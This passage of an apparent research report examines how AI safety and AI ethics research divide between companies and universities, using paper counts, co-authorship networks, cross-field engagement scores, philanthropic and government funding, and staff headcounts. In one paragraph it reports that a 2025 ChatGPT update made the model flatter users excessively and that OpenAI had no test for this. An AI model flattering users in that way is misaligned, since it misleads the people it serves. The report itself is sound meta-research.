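No company papers were found on AI control or on the safety of systems in which several AIs interact, although researchers outside these companies had begun to explore both. Company safety research therefore concentrated on a few approaches, and the largest, human feedback, is alignment in the strict sense.

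The study by Delaney and colleagues has no category for ethics and includes no university papers, so it cannot by itself test the claim about sectors. Strauss and colleagues say their later comparison broadly confirms its results, but the two studies aren't fully independent because the later one took part of its OpenAI and Anthropic data from the earlier one.

In a newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model estimated from each title whether the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The share of safety items rose at OpenAI and, more slightly, at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

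These trends call for caution, because a title is weak evidence of what a paper is about, and a company chooses what goes on its blog more carefully than what goes into an index of papers. Anthropic's 86 posts also cover five years, so a few dozen extra posts about products could reduce the share about safety even if its safety research grew. The author suggests a similar possible explanation. The count does not contradict the findings of Strauss and colleagues, because a company can devote a growing share of its safety papers to alignment while safety becomes a smaller share of everything it publishes.

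Companies contribute to only a small share of the safety research at the large machine learning conferences. The conference tracker searched the opening pages and acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers accepted since 2019 for a list of known safety organisations and funders. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the papers.

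The order changes when each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, then comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. DeepMind's researchers led fewer than half of the safety papers they appear on, much as Google's did in fairness research.

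However, the tracker's rules favour the first two. A company gets credit for leading a paper only if its own authors led it, whereas a fellowship programme can get credit even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. The tracker's makers also say they assigned papers to Mila generously, and that the companies' numbers would rise considerably under equally generous rules.

Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from outside the organisations and funders on the list. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to one of them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Many of the other 804 probably come from ordinary university departments, but the list does not include every company, and its makers have not sorted the papers by sector. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to change this pattern.

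### Relative specialisation in an invented example

If companies published 60 alignment papers and 15 ethics papers in one year, and universities published 300 of each, companies' relative specialisation in alignment would be (60 ÷ 15) ÷ (300 ÷ 300) = 4, even though universities published five times as many alignment papers.

The figure of 4 depends on which papers belong to which sector. The table shows how it changes under four adjustments, each made separately to the original numbers.

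| Adjustment | Companies: alignment / ethics | Universities: alignment / ethics | Relative specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 15 | 300 / 300 | 4 |
| Joint papers go only to the sector that led them | 30 / 15 | 300 / 300 | 2 |
| University papers with company funding go to companies | 160 / 15 | 200 / 300 | 16 |
| Papers go to the sector where the authors did the work | 60 / 25 | 300 / 290 | 2.3 |
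| Unpublished company studies count | 60 / 60 | 300 / 300 | 1 |

Joint authorship distorts the comparison only when it is more common in one field than in the other. If 30 of the companies' 60 alignment papers were university projects with one or two company co-authors, and the original count included them under both sectors, counting them only for the universities would lower relative specialisation from 4 to 2. It would stay at 4 if half of the companies' ethics papers were also university projects and were counted the same way. Google's much smaller share of first authors in fairness research suggests that the effect could be large in ethics too.

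Company funding has the opposite effect. Suppose companies paid for 100 of the universities' alignment papers. A count by employer attributes these papers to academia, although the companies may have chosen the subject. Counting them as industry papers instead raises relative specialisation to 16. That overcorrects if the academics would have done the same research with other funding, which affiliation data can't show.

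The third adjustment is for researchers who change sector. Suppose the researchers behind ten ethics papers did the work at a company, then moved to universities and listed their new employers on the papers. Crediting those papers to the company reduces relative specialisation to about 2.3. Moves in the other direction would have the opposite effect, for example if new company staff publish their doctoral work under the company's name. Some people also hold jobs in both sectors. Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single affiliation, favouring one of their eleven institutions when an author had several, but this rule can't show where the person did the research.

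Unpublished work is the hardest distortion to correct because nobody outside the companies knows how much there is. If companies had also done 45 unpublished bias studies, relative specialisation would be 1, meaning that the two sectors had identical priorities. If they had instead done 60 unpublished alignment studies, relative specialisation would be 8.

The measure is unstable when the numbers are small, as the real figures on deployed systems show. Companies published 24 papers on factual and coding errors and 8 on misinformation, while universities published 28 and 53. By the same calculation, companies lean towards errors over misinformation by a factor of 5.7 compared with universities. Four more company papers on misinformation would have reduced that to 3.8.

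### What a company gains by publishing

A published paper shows that someone did the research and wanted it to be public. University researchers need publications for their careers, so they eventually publish most of their finished work. A company can use a result without publishing it, and Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why it might. Publishing may help competitors build better products, attackers defeat a safeguard, or foreign governments catch up. Often the staff just don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

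These reasons affect some subjects more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research fairly safe to publish, but think some research on robustness to attacks is better kept private. The difference between 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers may therefore reflect what companies are willing to release as much as what they work on.

Bias audits are probably among the least attractive results for a company to publish. Strauss and colleagues argue that detailed records of how products behave could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which no company wants to advertise when it could be sued. A lender that finds its model gives women lower credit limits can fix the model quietly, while a university team that finds the same fault can publish it and has no product to protect. Universities would then publish more papers on bias than companies even if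 both put equal effort into it.

The same reasoning doesn't guarantee that companies will publish their alignment work. A good method for training on human feedback makes a chatbot more useful, so a company may prefer to keep it from rivals. But it can also attract customers and recruits, and Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped make both OpenAI and Anthropic prominent. Paper counts may well exaggerate how strongly companies favour alignment over ethics, though no one has measured by how much.

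Incentives also affect what companies research. Delaney and colleagues examined three: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Work on human feedback improves both reputation and usefulness, because it makes chatbots less likely to offend people and more helpful, and it is the subject on which the three companies in their study published most. Strauss and colleagues add a non-commercial motive, the concern about existential risk that influenced the early alignment field. This is plausible, since all three companies Delaney and colleagues studied were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Publication counts can't separate this concern from commercial motives, since either could lead a company to publish many papers on human feedback.

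Counts of papers include a company's internal testing and research only if the company publishes it. After an update in spring 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. In a passage quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, the company admitted that it had no specific test for flattery before release. It also mentioned research under way on emotional reliance that was not yet part of its release process.

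## How often the two groups write together or cite each other

Safety and ethics researchers mostly write with people in their own field, and few papers in either field discuss the other at any length. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one by Roytburg and Miller on co-authorship and one by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh on how far papers in one field take up the positions and concerns of the other. The separation they found is probably real, though weaker than their headline figures suggest. Neither study split its results by sector, so they are poor evidence on whether companies and universities divide the two subjects between them.

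### How a co-authorship network works

In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line, called a tie, joins any two who have written a paper together. Suppose Amara, Ben and Chen write a safety paper, Dora and Emil write an ethics paper, and Chen and Dora write a third. The network has five ties: three among the safety researchers, one between the ethics researchers, and one between Chen and Dora.

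Homophily is the share of ties that join people in the same group. Here, four of the five ties do, or 80%. That figure means little until it is compared with chance. Random pairing would give 40%, because four of the ten possible pairs among the five people are within a group.

Researchers also study the paths through a network. The shortest path from Amara to Emil takes three steps, through Chen and Dora. Every path between the two groups uses the tie between Chen and Dora, so those two act as bridges. If Chen left the network, no path would connect the two groups.

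Roytburg and Miller built a network like this from researchers whose conference papers they had sorted into safety, ethics and mixed. They left out authors with only one paper in the collection, because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse. This removed 78% of the authors and left 4,564, so the results may not apply to newcomers or occasional contributors.

### How strongly authors keep to their own field

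Roytburg and Miller report homophily, the share of ties that stay within a group, of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a tie between the groups lowers both the safety and ethics figures but is counted only once in the total. The three percentages fit a network with 277 ties between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors for every 100 ties across the groups. Homophily is then 277 out of 377 for safety, 214 out of 314 for ethics, and 491 out of 591 overall.

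The network has 1,233 "pure" safety authors, whose papers matched only safety keywords, and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If these 2,236 people paired up at random, about 50.5% of ties would fall inside a group (about 30.4% between two safety authors and 20.1% between two ethics authors), well below the observed 83.1%.

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. In the first, they kept every tie in place and reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the second, they kept each author's number of ties but changed whom the ties led to. They ran each model 1,000 times and report that the observed homophily would be very unlikely under either (p well below 0.01).

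Mixed authors, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%), don't clearly fit into either the benchmark or the homophily figures. By the published definitions, a pure safety author has only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author has only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together, and homophily among pure authors would have to be 100%. In the example above, if Chen and Dora's joint paper is about safety, Dora has one paper in each field and becomes a mixed author.

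The published figure is 83.1%, and the three percentages leave no room for ties to a third group, so Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned mixed authors to whichever field they leaned towards, though they do not describe doing this. If they did assign authors this way, they are wrong to say that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one field, because many of those authors have worked on both. The chance benchmark barely changes, at 50.6% when estimated from the ties themselves.

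The 51% figure for repeat authors may partly reflect the number of papers they wrote, since each additional paper gives them another chance to use keywords from both lists. Only about 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed. A researcher who writes "explainability" in one abstract and "transparency" in the next counts as mixed without having changed subject. Even so, half of the repeat authors have published under both vocabularies, so the network doesn't look like two isolated communities.

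A more serious problem with the 83.1% is that co-authors get matching labels partly because of how the labels are assigned. Authors are labelled by their papers, and a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. Suppose a coin toss decided each paper's field, and each author wrote three papers and was labelled by the majority. Two authors who shared one paper would then land in the same group 62.5% of the time, and two who shared two papers would do so 75% of the time. Neither null model corrects for this, because both break the link between a paper and its authors' labels. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

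Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, in which a tie joins two papers that share an author. Each paper's label comes from its own keywords, so the problem does not arise. Homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 50% for random pairing. This is better evidence that people who publish repeatedly tend to stay in one field, though the result is less dramatic. More than half of the ties involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper, compared with about two thirds under random pairing.

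### Whether a few people hold the fields together

In the author network, 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors run through the best-connected 1% of authors (about 46 people), and 88.1% run through the top 5%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite and is extremely fragile. To test this, they removed the best-connected authors step by step, both in this network and in the two null models. The table shows the percentage of shortest paths between the groups that ran through the top authors.

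| Authors removed | Top 1%, observed | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, ties rewired | Top 5%, observed | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 63.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 18.3 |

Shuffling the labels makes "safety" and "ethics" arbitrary groups, yet the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths between them. Only about five percentage points of the 58.0% are therefore specific to the two fields. The rest comes from the structure of the network, in which a few prolific people link almost everyone. The lower figure for the rewired network suggests that these people carry more paths than their number of ties alone would imply, but this is true of paths in general, not just those between safety and ethics.

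The table does not support Roytburg and Miller's claim that connectivity drops much faster in the real network than in the null models. When they removed 200 authors, the share carried by the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired ties. The top 1% figure reaches zero in all three after 100 removals, presumably because everyone in the original top 1% had been removed by then. A falling share may also only mean that paths take other routes. Showing that the fields become disconnected would require counting the pairs that lose all contact.

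One result from the removals does support part of their argument. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so those authors had a disproportionately large share of the ties between the groups.

In the network, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% expected from shuffled labels. Roytburg and Miller read this as a barrier to collaboration, but part of the apparent distance comes from the ethics network itself being loosely connected. Safety authors can reach 23.6% of other safety authors in five steps, while ethics authors can reach only 15.0% of other ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of a given ethics author. By seven steps, the difference between pairs across the fields (33.8%) and pairs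 within them (34.8% on average) is no longer statistically significant.

The 21.5% may also be too high. Shuffling labels doesn't change the paths between authors, so the expected figure should equal the average over all pairs of authors in the two groups. For the pure authors, that average is about 18.6%. The shuffle may also have assigned labels to mixed authors, who have probably worked with more people. If so, the separation between the fields accounts for a shortfall closer to two percentage points than five.

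### How often papers discuss the other field

Co-authorship doesn't capture the influence of people who read each other's work without collaborating. Citations would capture some of it, but Roytburg and Miller decided against using them because a citation doesn't clearly show how an author received a work. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* describes a plan to build citation networks from philosophy databases and other sources, but only for AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's work comes closest to a count of citations between the fields. They recorded whether each paper refers to the other field at all, and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers in their collection never do.

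Their 3,555 papers come from FAccT and AIES for ethics and from a curated collection for safety. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. The integration score measures how far it brings the concerns of both together. Treating 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

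- Disengagement (both scores low) covers papers that stay within their own field.
- Radical confrontation (high engagement, low integration) covers papers that reject the other field's position. Some ethics papers, for example, argue that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.
- Compartmentalised coexistence (low engagement, high integration) covers papers that include both fields' concerns but avoid the disagreements between them.
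- Critical bridging (both scores high) covers papers that face the disagreements and still look for common ground.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Radical confrontation | 1.48% (26 papers) | 0.34% (6 papers) | 32 papers |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 1.36% (24 papers) | 2.71% (48 papers) | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | 1.19% (21 papers) | 2.14% (38 papers) | 59 papers |

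Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field openly. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers reject it. Bridging is about equally common among these papers (4.8% in ethics and 5.4% in safety), so safety has the larger share of bridging papers mostly because its papers mention ethics more often. Open rejection is rare in both fields, with 32 such papers in the whole collection.

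Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but their 95.4% includes every paper with two low scores, whatever the reason. A FAccT paper on whether a lender's model gives women lower credit limits would count simply because it leaves out the loss of human control over AI, which it has no need to discuss. The safety collection includes technical work on mislabelled data and continual learning, where there is just as little reason to mention ethics. The figure also lacks a benchmark like the null models for networks. If only 5% of privacy papers discuss fairness researchers' positions, 95.4% would be normal for neighbouring specialisms.

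The two fields share more subject matter than might be expected from the 95.4% figure. One author labelled the risks and remedies in each paper, first using separate lists for each field and then using both lists together. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the labels on ethics papers and 28% of those on safety papers came from the other field's list. The language of the two collections has also grown more similar, mainly because the wording of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent convergence by making all scientific prose more alike.

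The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment. Bridging papers tend to apply a safety method, such as reward modelling, to the ethical question of whose values should count. Confrontational papers often challenge this approach by questioning whether anyone can combine disputed values into a single training target.

The fields also have similar doubts about evidence. About three quarters of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, in either field, discuss what evidence can support safety claims. Eriksson and colleagues, on the ethics side, complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Levinstein and Herrmann, who work on safety, find that a probe meant to detect whether a model "believes" a sentence may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. These criticisms are much the same, but the papers that make them seldom discuss the other field's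 position on the issue.

### How far to trust the coding

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores by coding 272 papers themselves. They used the 172 papers that the model had first placed outside disengagement and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if two people each call 90 out of 100 papers disengaged, they would agree on about 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 90, they have reached 8 of the 18 possible further agreements, so kappa is 0.44.

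Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, values usually labelled "moderate" and "fair". Where the scores differed, the authors read the model's reasons and changed their own judgement if they found them convincing. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, which the authors call substantial.

The authors had seen the model's argument before they changed their minds, so the later figures are not independent evidence that the model was right. A fluent explanation can persuade people even when the score is wrong. The first figures better indicate how well a fresh reader would reproduce the coding, and they suggest that many papers near the borders between modes could be reclassified. With only 59 bridging papers and 32 confrontational ones, a few dozen changes could alter the comparison between fields.

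The main result, that the great majority of papers are disengaged, is safer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not report how many of the 100 randomly chosen papers they would have moved out of the disengaged category. Even if they would have moved none, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, meaning roughly 100 papers were wrongly counted as disengaged. Correcting these would lower the disengaged share from 95.4% to between 92% and 93%.

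Kasirzadeh's affiliation with Google DeepMind is also relevant, because the safety collection includes DeepMind papers and the study finds ethics papers more confrontational than safety papers. Nothing in the methods suggests that the affiliation influenced the result, and the authors have published their prompts, code and annotated data for others to check. The scores cannot show why researchers ignore the other field. Researchers' own accounts, such as those Bo and colleagues gathered, are better suited to that question.

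### What separation shows about companies and universities

The homophily figure alone cannot support or refute the claim that companies work on alignment while universities work on ethics. Suppose companies and universities each employed 50 alignment researchers and 50 ethics researchers, and nobody wrote with anyone in the other field. Homophily would be 100%, even though both sectors had the same priorities. It would drop to 50% if half of all ties crossed between the fields, even if companies employed only alignment researchers and universities only ethics researchers.

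Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, funding streams and academic departments, but their network contains no information about funding or employers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more cautiously say that funding and institutions, which their study leaves out, may be the main causes of confrontation between the fields.

Splitting their collection by sector now would not settle the matter, because they searched company laboratories for safety papers but not for ethics papers.

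There is some evidence about how academia and industry work together within safety research. *What holds AI safety together?*, by two PhD students in social science, maps 1,815 authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Academic and company authors form distinct clusters, but more than 95% of all authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% have affiliations with several institutions, but this group makes up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lie on the shortest path between two others. Most people in the group changed institution in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central in the network than the leading universities, which suggests that their staff write more with one another.

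The students also measured assortativity between institutions, which is 0 when institutions choose partners without regard to type and 1 when they work only with their own type. The result was 0.087. The same calculation for Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics authors gives about 0.66. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because one network joins institutions and the other joins people, and the way Roytburg and Miller labelled authors inflates their figure. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that safety and ethics authors work together less readily than companies and universities do within safety.

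The safety network has weaknesses too. The students chose the 200 papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and readers of their post objected that the sample was small. One reader also pointed to research fellowships whose mentors come from other institutions. Fellows may list the university where they are studying, which would credit universities with work done elsewhere and make them look more central than they are.

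Splitting both fields by sector is technically feasible. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) extracted and classified author affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 AAAI and IJCAI conference papers from 2010 to 2023. AAAI is also one of the twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's collection, and both teams have released their data. Researchers could combine the two datasets, at least for AAAI papers from 2020 to 2023, to see whether ties between companies and universities are rarer than ties between safety and ethics.

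## Where the money and the staff go

Philanthropists commit several times as much money to AI safety as to AI ethics, at least in the larger programmes. Their largest grants go mainly to non-profits, which the popular contrast between companies and universities leaves out. Government programmes are much smaller and seem more evenly divided between the two subjects. Companies seldom disclose what they spend on either, so most of the evidence about them comes from headcounts and from the teams they set up and close, which have included both safety and ethics teams.

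### Promised, awarded and spent

A foundation may promise a sum for a programme, award parts of it to named recipients, and then pay them over several years, so the totals promised, awarded and paid differ.

The largest pledge on the ethics side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. In October 2025 it announced $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*).

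Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest safety funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

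On these figures, Coefficient's commitments in 2025 were 3.5 times Humanity AI's yearly average. However, Coefficient appears to count a grant's full value in the year it commits the money, even if the grant covers several years. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on controlling untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

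Suppose Coefficient pays half of each commitment in the year it makes it and half the next year. In 2025 it would have paid half of $168 million and half of $351 million, or about $260 million, which is 2.6 times Humanity AI's average. For 2026 the same method gives about $675 million, nearly seven times the average. Safety is ahead either way, but commitments exaggerate the lead while a funder is growing this fast. Recipients report what they have actually spent only in their own accounts, usually much later.

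### What the foundations pay for

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. That grant exceeds a year of Humanity AI's promised funding. Twelve days after first speaking with the founder, Coefficient also approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 giving across all causes at over $1 billion, so AI safety made up only about a third of the total.

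Humanity AI's $500 million covers much more than research on AI ethics. The coalition's five priorities are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. It counts automated credit decisions as part of security, so a study of a lender's model that gives women lower credit limits could qualify for funding. A campaign to protect artists' work from copying could also qualify, though few people would count it as AI ethics research.

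Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from the coalition's pooled fund, made in May 2026. Ten organisations received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which both study the social harms of AI, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on it. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss how AI should be built and used. The remaining $10 million in the headline figure was set aside for a later open call. The $8 million awarded is 1.6% of the $500 million, but that figure excludes the member foundations' own grants.

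None of these first grants went to a university, and Coefficient's largest announced grants also went to independent organisations. But safety funders do support universities. Semafor reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, ETO's parent centre, received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what other safety funders gave in 2025. The largest were Longview Philanthropy ($60 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($35 million) and Macroscopic ($30 million). Together with two smaller funders and Coefficient's own figure, the total is about $490 million, of which Coefficient gave roughly 70%. The bulletin's estimate for Coefficient is higher, at $400 million, but it is based on public grant lists that may cover a wider range of work. According to the bulletin, some money also appears twice in its figures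 because funders give to each other.

The bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, but several are little more than guesses. The $350 million for Longview, for example, is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess at safety's share of the $1 billion the foundation plans to give to all causes.

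No comparable list of ethics funders seems to exist, so part of safety's funding lead may arise because its funding is better recorded. Grants from a handful of donors with an explicit interest in AI safety are easy to add up. Ethics money is more scattered, and some of it never appears as a grant. When a law or philosophy professor writes about fairness in lending, the university usually pays for the work through the professor's salary. University salaries also support safety research by permanent staff, but that research needs expensive computing as well, which makes large grants more necessary.

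### Government programmes and company grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $10.9 million to 11 university-led projects through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. HigherGov's funding listing, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), gives the available funding as $20 million. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, so the $10.9 million may cover only the first round.

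Most of these projects are about safety in the engineering sense, covering self-driving cars, robots, power grids and systems that meet unfamiliar conditions. Only two concentrate on generative AI. One of these, led by UCLA, is meant both to prevent discrimination and to align systems with human values, so it could count towards either field. Counting the whole programme as alignment funding would overstate how much money goes to alignment.

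The closest NSF programme for ethics was on fairness in AI, which NSF and Amazon announced in 2019. Each promised up to $10 million over three years, or up to about $6.7 million a year in total. NSF's programmes therefore offered about $20 million for each subject, with Amazon sharing the cost of the fairness research and Open Philanthropy giving $5 million towards the safety research. A company paying academics to study fairness is the opposite of what the popular saying would suggest.

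Britain has a fund specifically for alignment, the Alignment Project. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), it has over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of roughly £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund. The government announced a second round for the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year.

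British public money also supports work closer to ethics. In 2023 UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a programme based at the University of Southampton. That is slightly more than the Alignment Project received, though "responsible AI" can include safety.

The table separates these sums by stage and converts them to yearly figures where the funder gave a period.

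| Programme | Subject | Total | Stage | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Safety | $351 million | Committed | About $260 million paid out, if each year's commitments last two years |
| Humanity AI | Ethics and public interest | $500 million | Promised | $100 million |
| Humanity AI pooled fund, first grants | Ethics and public interest | $8 million | Awarded | – |
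| NSF safe learning | Safety | $10.9 million | Awarded | – |
| NSF and Amazon fairness programme | Ethics | Up to $20 million | Promised | Up to $6.7 million |
| UK Alignment Project | Alignment | Over £27 million | Awarded | – |
| Responsible AI UK | Mostly ethics | £31 million | Promised | – |

Companies also fund outside researchers directly. In December 2023 OpenAI offered universities, non-profits and individuals $10 million in grants for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Such grants can draw academics towards alignment.

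The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 American community organisations in December 2025, about $195,000 each, followed by another $9.5 million. The foundation has promised a further $50 million for 2026. Recipients could spend the first grants on their general work, and little of this money is likely to produce research on AI ethics.

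### Funders named in safety papers

The conference tracker's search of acknowledgements found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy was credited far more often than the other philanthropic funders, but in only about 5% of the papers.

Acknowledgements understate Open Philanthropy's role. A grant to an organisation can pay a researcher's salary for years without any paper naming the original donor. Money can also pass through an intermediary. If a team with a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant thanks only NSF, a reader cannot tell that Open Philanthropy supplied part of the programme's money. Grants for policy work, training or a new institute may produce no conference papers. The tracker also searched only the first acknowledgements passage it found, so it could miss a credit in an appendix.

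Counting papers also hides the size of the grants, because a travel stipend and a grant that supports a whole laboratory can each produce one acknowledgement. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, often to individuals, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* guesses that it gives about $3 million a year. Coefficient committed more than a hundred times that amount in 2025 but has only twelve times as many acknowledgements. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because they cover different years, but small grants to people who write papers are clearly more visible in this data than large grants to institutions.

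There are no matching figures for ethics papers because the tracker's search covered only papers classified as safety. Someone could search the ethics and fairness papers in the same dataset for Ford, MacArthur, Amazon and NSF.

### How many people work on safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed count of safety staff. Counting part-time jobs as fractions of full-time ones, it estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. The 2022 version estimated 300 and 100.

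The analysis listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, and estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. It is hard to tell from outside how many employees of a large company work on safety, so those figures are guesses. The analysis counted about 30 people at Google DeepMind, while one reader thought the true number was above 40. Another reader noticed that one organisation appeared twice in the technical dataset, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

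The growth rates are even less certain. The 2025 analysis assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so DeepMind's 30 safety researchers count from the company's founding in 2010. This overstates past staffing and understates growth. Comparing the two editions overstates growth, because the newer one includes organisations that the older one missed. A reader who examined these revisions suggested that the current total could also be 50 to 100% too low.

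The headcount omits university staff who work on safety part of the time, because they do not belong to a safety organisation. It would leave out, for example, a machine-learning professor who divides her year between alignment and ordinary language-model research. This is the most important omission for a comparison of sectors, since it means the headcount covers specialist organisations much better than universities.

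Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a newer, rough count of safety staff, limited to leading AI companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. Mentat objects that the count was made without defining safety work. The employee total also includes people in sales, law and administration, so safety's share of the research staff is probably higher.

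Even a small share of staff can cost a lot of money. Assuming an average of $500,000 a year each, companies would spend about $187 million a year on pay for the 373, more than half of what Coefficient committed in 2025. The computing these staff use would add to that. Philanthropic totals alone therefore give a poor idea of how safety funding divides between companies and everyone else.

Fewer people work on alignment in the strict sense, and researchers disagree about how many fewer. *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. It listed one research centre, probably one new organisation, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals, and described most other safety work as indirect. A commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment research, counting work on present systems whose methods may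 carry over to stronger ones. The post's writers later called its original title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they had little confidence about where to draw the line. The commenter's figure better fits this report's use of "alignment", which doesn't require the system to be superintelligent.

No one seems to have published a comparable worldwide count of AI ethics staff. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft said that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time. Its full-time responsible AI staff would therefore be about as large as OpenAI's safety staff in Olson's count, but Microsoft's "responsible AI" includes safety as well as ethics.

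Author counts are a rough substitute for staff counts. In Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network, pure safety authors outnumber pure ethics authors by only about 1.2 to one. That gap is much smaller than the funding gap, even though the network leaves out most philosophers and lawyers. The difference may arise because ethics depends more on salaried academics, while safety depends more on grants and company pay.

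### Teams that companies created and closed

Several companies cut ethics teams in 2022 and 2023. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Two months later Twitter laid off almost all of its machine learning ethics team in the mass job cuts after Elon Musk bought the company. In 2021 that team had published evidence of racial bias in Twitter's image-cropping tool.

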